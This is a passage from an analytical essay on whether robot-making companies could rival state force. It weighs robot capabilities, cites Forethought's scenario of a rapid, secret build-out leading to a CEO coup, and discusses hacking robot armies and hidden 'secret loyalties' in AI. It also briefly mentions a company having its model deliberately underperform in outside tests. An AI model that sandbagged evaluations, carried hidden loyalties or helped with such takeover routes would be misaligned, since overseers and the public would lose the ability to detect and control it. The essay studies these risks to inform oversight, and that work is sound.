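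| Mass production | Not at all. A few hundred robots are enough | A little. The firm can buy several thousand | Decisive. The army wears the fleet down |
| Robots that build robots | Not at all. The site needs no new robots | Not at all. The struggle ends before new factories could help | Somewhat. Workers can strike and suppliers can stop selling, but this takes months |

Autonomy matters most by this test because it is the only ability whose absence gives the state more than a little help at every level. Without it, a national fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would need about 420,000 teleoperators, assuming one operator's post per robot and 4.2 employees to staff each post. Rather than defeat them in battle, the state could offer an amnesty to those who stopped work, prosecute those who carried on, and wait for enough of them to quit.

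The other ratings depend heavily on the level of conflict. Mass production is irrelevant to a siege of one factory but decisive in a national war. Resistance to jamming matters most in a capital, where government jammers can reach nearly the whole battlefield.

The abilities in the table partly depend on one another. A fleet that cannot handle unfamiliar objects will have trouble repairing itself, and a teleoperated fleet is vulnerable to jamming unless every robot is connected by cable. A firm without dexterity or autonomy would therefore lose more than the table's row for that ability shows. Binder gives a reason to worry less about dexterity, at least in factories. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and a robot arm could have tools fixed directly to it and need no fingers. That would help a firm in plants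 it designed, but not in a ministry, where robots would have to use door handles.

Removing one ability at a time also hides cases where one ability can replace another. A firm can make up for breakdowns by repairing robots or building new ones, so self-repair looks unimportant in the table partly because the firm still has its factories.

Better robots don't stop the police from arresting a firm's directors or a court from freezing its accounts. To rival the state, even a firm that had crossed all six thresholds would need an owner who was already beyond the reach of the police and courts, or who could act faster than the courts.

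### What different writers think matters most

Forethought and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, both put great weight on the danger of removing people who could refuse orders. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. Davidson told Filan in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president who wanted to seize power would get little help from them. An automated army would remove that obstacle, and he said robots programmed to follow the commander-in-chief might be legal under current law.

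These arguments support the high rating for autonomy, but they are mostly about governments. A president already has an army to automate, but a firm would have to build or capture one.

Binder makes the best case for self-building industry, though the argument is about states rather than firms. Military power still rests on industrial capacity, and an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, with no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. A country with a small population could then field more firepower than a much larger one. In a war that lasted years, self-building industry would probably matter more than anything else in the table. It would matter much less in a week-long crisis, because the firm would have to fight with what it had already built.

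RethinkX holds that the installed base, meaning the robots already at work, is what matters. It compares these robots to the car plants that switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The comparison suits a government better than a firm, since governments ordered and paid for those tanks. An installed base also helps a firm only if the firm can still command the robots. Of all the answers, this one seems the weakest for firms, although it would be much stronger if one maker had kept control of most of the robots in a country.

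AI for weapons research and hacking might also matter much more than the robots. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and 10 million on weapons research. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

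The Marines in this comparison already have their rifles, while a company with brilliant designs would still have to test and build its weapons. If a new weapon took ten years, six for design and four for testing and production, cutting the design time to a tenth would reduce the total to 4.6 years. That is a big improvement, but still too slow to surprise a government next month. The gain would be larger for small drones, whose designers in Ukraine already work in cycles of weeks, according to RUSI. So this answer depends more on the physical thresholds than it first appears to, especially for large weapons.

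Hacking depends much less on a firm's own robots, because the attacker could use somebody else's. Forethought describes an attacker who disables some of an army's robots and takes control of the rest. It considers this possible because one company's AI might design most military systems and reuse the same software, so a few flaws would make many machines vulnerable. It also says that armies don't yet have enough autonomous systems for such an attack to work as a coup. A state that automates its army would therefore create the opportunity for one.

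Governments have started to treat AI models' hacking ability as a security matter. Binder notes that the United States put temporary export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of how well such models can hack. The case shows how capable these models have become, and that the government could still restrict a leading AI company.

If one firm's AI were years ahead of everyone else's, that lead would probably matter more than any of the abilities in the table, because the firm could use it to acquire them. If several firms and governments have similar AI, autonomy is the better answer.

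### Forethought's rapid, secret build-out

The best-known account of a company that does get so far ahead is a scenario that Forethought calls a "rapid, secret build-out of military force". It rests on a chain of claims:

1. Today a government would notice a private army and shut it down early.
2. One company's AI learns to do AI research without people. The company pulls far ahead of its rivals, and only a few executives can use its best systems.
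3. Those systems do more thinking about weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.
4. AI also takes over physical work, so the company can design and make weapons without any employee who might report it.
5. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots.
6. Courts and legislatures move too slowly to stop its growth.
7. When the government finally tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons, and they finish before the state can respond.

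In Forethought's illustration, tiny drones "neutralise" key military and government officials, and thousands more patrol the capital while the chief executive takes over as head of state.

The claim about private armies is broadly right, but governments have not always stopped the ones they could see. The Russian government knew about Wagner and funded it because it was useful. A government might also tolerate a robot company that supplied its army or kept its economy growing.

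The company's factories and money are public, and it hides only what it might do with them. Forethought calls it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build weapons in secret from the start than to build an industrial giant first. Its historical precedent is Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution helped it conquer territory around the world. But British industry belonged to thousands of firms and employed huge numbers of people, while a small group might control an automated industry by itself.

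Forethought cites competition law to explain why the state would be slow to act. Complex cases often take years, and a monopoly is legal in the United States if the company does nothing anti-competitive. A chief executive could also make the company look smaller by using subsidiaries and allies' firms. They could lobby to delay new laws too, since blocking a political decision is usually easier than getting one made.

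This is realistic for a competition case, but governments have faster tools when they see a threat to security or safety. The controls on Claude Fable 5, for example, took days. The scenario therefore depends on officials treating the company only as a competition problem until very late. That could happen, particularly if the company was popular and the economy depended on it. It seems less likely if the company had also stopped employing people, because the workers it laid off would know that its factories ran by themselves.

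The technical claims are harder to judge. Davidson told AXRP that a similar route for a head of state relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" ideas about what superintelligent AI could do with a few automated factories. He put the chance of any kind of AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that perhaps two of the necessary steps were each about 40 per cent likely, which multiplies to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state offer separate routes. The factory scenario is only one part of that total, so its probability would be well below 10 per cent if his figure is right.

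### Whether the secret could survive

Once the factories exist, the firm has to hide only the switch from making civilian goods to making weapons. The length of that switch and the number of sites involved matter more than the size of the industry.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that converting a factory takes ten days and that inspectors who would recognise a weapon visit each factory at random, once every 30 days on average. A single factory has about a 72 per cent chance of finishing before an inspector comes (e^(−10/30)). If the company needs 20 factories, the chance that all of them finish unvisited is about one in 800 (e^(−200/30)). A company could therefore plausibly hide a project that fits in one building, but would have very little chance of hiding the conversion of a whole industry.

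A force aimed at a capital might fit in one building. Ukraine produced about 4 million drones and ground robots in 2025, or roughly 11,000 a day, so a few thousand small drones would be a modest order for a large automated plant. A national war would need far more of everything for months, and by then the effort would no longer be secret.

Few governments have inspectors like those in this example, who check whether a robot factory has started making weapons, because they have not yet had a reason to. The danger is greatest if automation arrives before such checks do. Forethought recommends that once AI becomes powerful at weapons research, no private company should pursue that research alone, and no small group of officials should do so without oversight from other parts of government. It also recommends that AI developers disclose how they use their computing power. Disclosure could give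 earlier warning than factory visits, because a company would have to design weapons before building them.

A state would also have its own AI to search tax records, shipments and satellite images for signs of trouble. That would help if the state's AI were nearly as good as the company's. If the company's AI were far better, the company might be better at making its records look ordinary.

### States can buy robots too

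The strongest objection to the idea of corporate rivalry is that states will have the same machines, often before firms do. The remove-one test did not account for this, because the state in it had no robots.

Armies have strong reasons to automate. According to RUSI, Russia has suffered about 1.4 million dead and wounded in Ukraine. Germany can barely find enough volunteers to reach its target of 260,000 soldiers, and China's workforce is due to shrink by at least a quarter by 2050. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2025, and China trains robots for combat in dedicated centres. No company has a comparable programme for its own use.

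A firm that builds up force faster than a state loses that advantage once the state copies its methods. If a firm begins with a hundredth of the state's force and doubles it every year, while the state's force doubles every two years, the firm needs about 13 years to catch up. If the state adopts the firm's methods after three years and matches its growth rate, the firm never exceeds 3 per cent of the state's force. A firm can overtake a state only if the state stays slow for a very long time or the firm's initial advantage is enormous.

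The state would also still be able to tax the firm, tap its communications, forbid suppliers to deal with it and, as a last resort, bomb its factories. Davidson told AXRP that a government could gain a lot of control over advanced AI if it tried, because of its "default monopoly on force" and its security agencies.

Heavy weapons are the least reliable item on this list. RUSI reports that in the war with Iran, defenders fired interceptors costing millions at drones costing a few thousand dollars each, and that the United States used about half its stock of Patriot missiles, which will take four to five years to replace. A company with enough cheap drones could create the same problem. But the drones in that war belonged to a state that had spent years stockpiling them without fear of a police raid.

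States can also waste their advantage by buying slowly, as the Pentagon's late drone deliveries showed. So the objection is persuasive against a general claim that robots will make companies as strong as governments, but less so when applied to particular companies and governments.

### When a firm could still get ahead

A firm would have its best chance of rivaling state force if it had exclusive access to advanced AI, since the state could not buy the same system. Forethought expects the best systems to end up in fewer hands, partly because companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research speeds up, a head start of a few months could become a huge lead in capability. A company might also hide that lead by having its model deliberately do badly in outside tests.

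Some evidence suggests the opposite. RUSI cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that Chinese models had essentially closed the gap with American ones, although China's private AI investment was less than 5 per cent of America's. Chinese developers did this partly by training their models on the American models' answers. This method works only on models that outsiders can use, so rivals could not use it to catch up with a company that kept its best system to itself. But that company would give up the income from selling the system while it needed trillions of dollars for factories.

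Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. His reasons are that they control large data centres, train the most advanced models, know best how to use them and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of people. He warns specifically that a company could use its products to brainwash its users. Such a company might never need robots, because it could win over the people who command the police.

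A firm could also become stronger than the state where the state is weak or small. If a robot maker put its main factories in a country with a few thousand soldiers, it could soon have more physical power than its host. The host might welcome this at first, for the taxes and the protection. Binder expects some governments to accept an automated industry that others refuse, and those least able to control it may be the most tempted. But larger states would limit what the firm could do with that power. France reversed the coup in Gabon within two days, and it would have at least as much reason to act against a company that was building weapons.

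The third opening is a state's dependence on the firm. eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027* describes Foundation's early plan to lease its Phantoms to governments and businesses rather than sell them, at about $100,000 per robot per year. At that price, an army leasing 5,000 robots would pay $500 million a year and own none of them. Foundation is too small to threaten anyone, but a successful company with the same contract could threaten to take the robots back or stop maintaining them.

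A company would find it much harder to command the army's robots than to withdraw them. Davidson told AXRP that a company would have difficulty using a secret loyalty it had built into its AI. Somebody might discover the loyalty years later with a new testing method, so the company would have to guard every old copy of the model. An army would also have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and outside contractors would review the designs. A president faces fewer of these difficulties because he or she can openly demand obedient robots and claim a legal right to them.

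States can reduce their dependence by buying from several suppliers. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could steer each robot while another company's could shut it down. A firm would then need its competitor's help to misuse the robots. The arrangement costs more, and it works only while at least two companies have good enough AI.

### Thresholds that strengthen the state

A capability threshold most helps whoever already has what is needed to use it. For autonomy, that means weapons, bases and a legal right to use force. A firm would be hurt more by lacking autonomy than by any other gap, but governments would probably benefit first if it arrived. A president with an automated army could ignore protesters, courts and generals in a way that one with human soldiers cannot.

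Armies also have an advantage in resisting jamming, because they have far more practice at it. Companies are more likely to develop dexterity and self-repair, because warehouses and factories will pay for them. But the companies will want to sell these capabilities, and governments have plenty of money to buy them.

Mass production helps whichever side can direct it, which in China is increasingly the government. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* describes an initiative from June 2026 that connects robot makers with factories, infrastructure and buyers, so that the state organises demand as well as funding supply. A maker that relies on the government for funding and customers has little room to defy it.

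Self-building industry could also strengthen governments against their own citizens. Binder argues that rulers have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. A government that owned or taxed an automated economy would need neither, much like one that lives on oil revenue. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in automated industry, and could lead in it even after losing the race to build advanced AI. One plausible reason is that such governments can order land, power and labour into new factories without waiting for consent.

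Government oversight of all weapons research would make a corporate army less likely, but would also give officials more control over the most powerful weapons. Amodei wants checks on both firms and governments. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with a judge or legal panel able to switch them off, and that the law ban their use at home, ideally by the police as well. If the ban covered the police and a firm used armed robots to defend its factory against a court order, the police would have to face them with human officers or unarmed robots.
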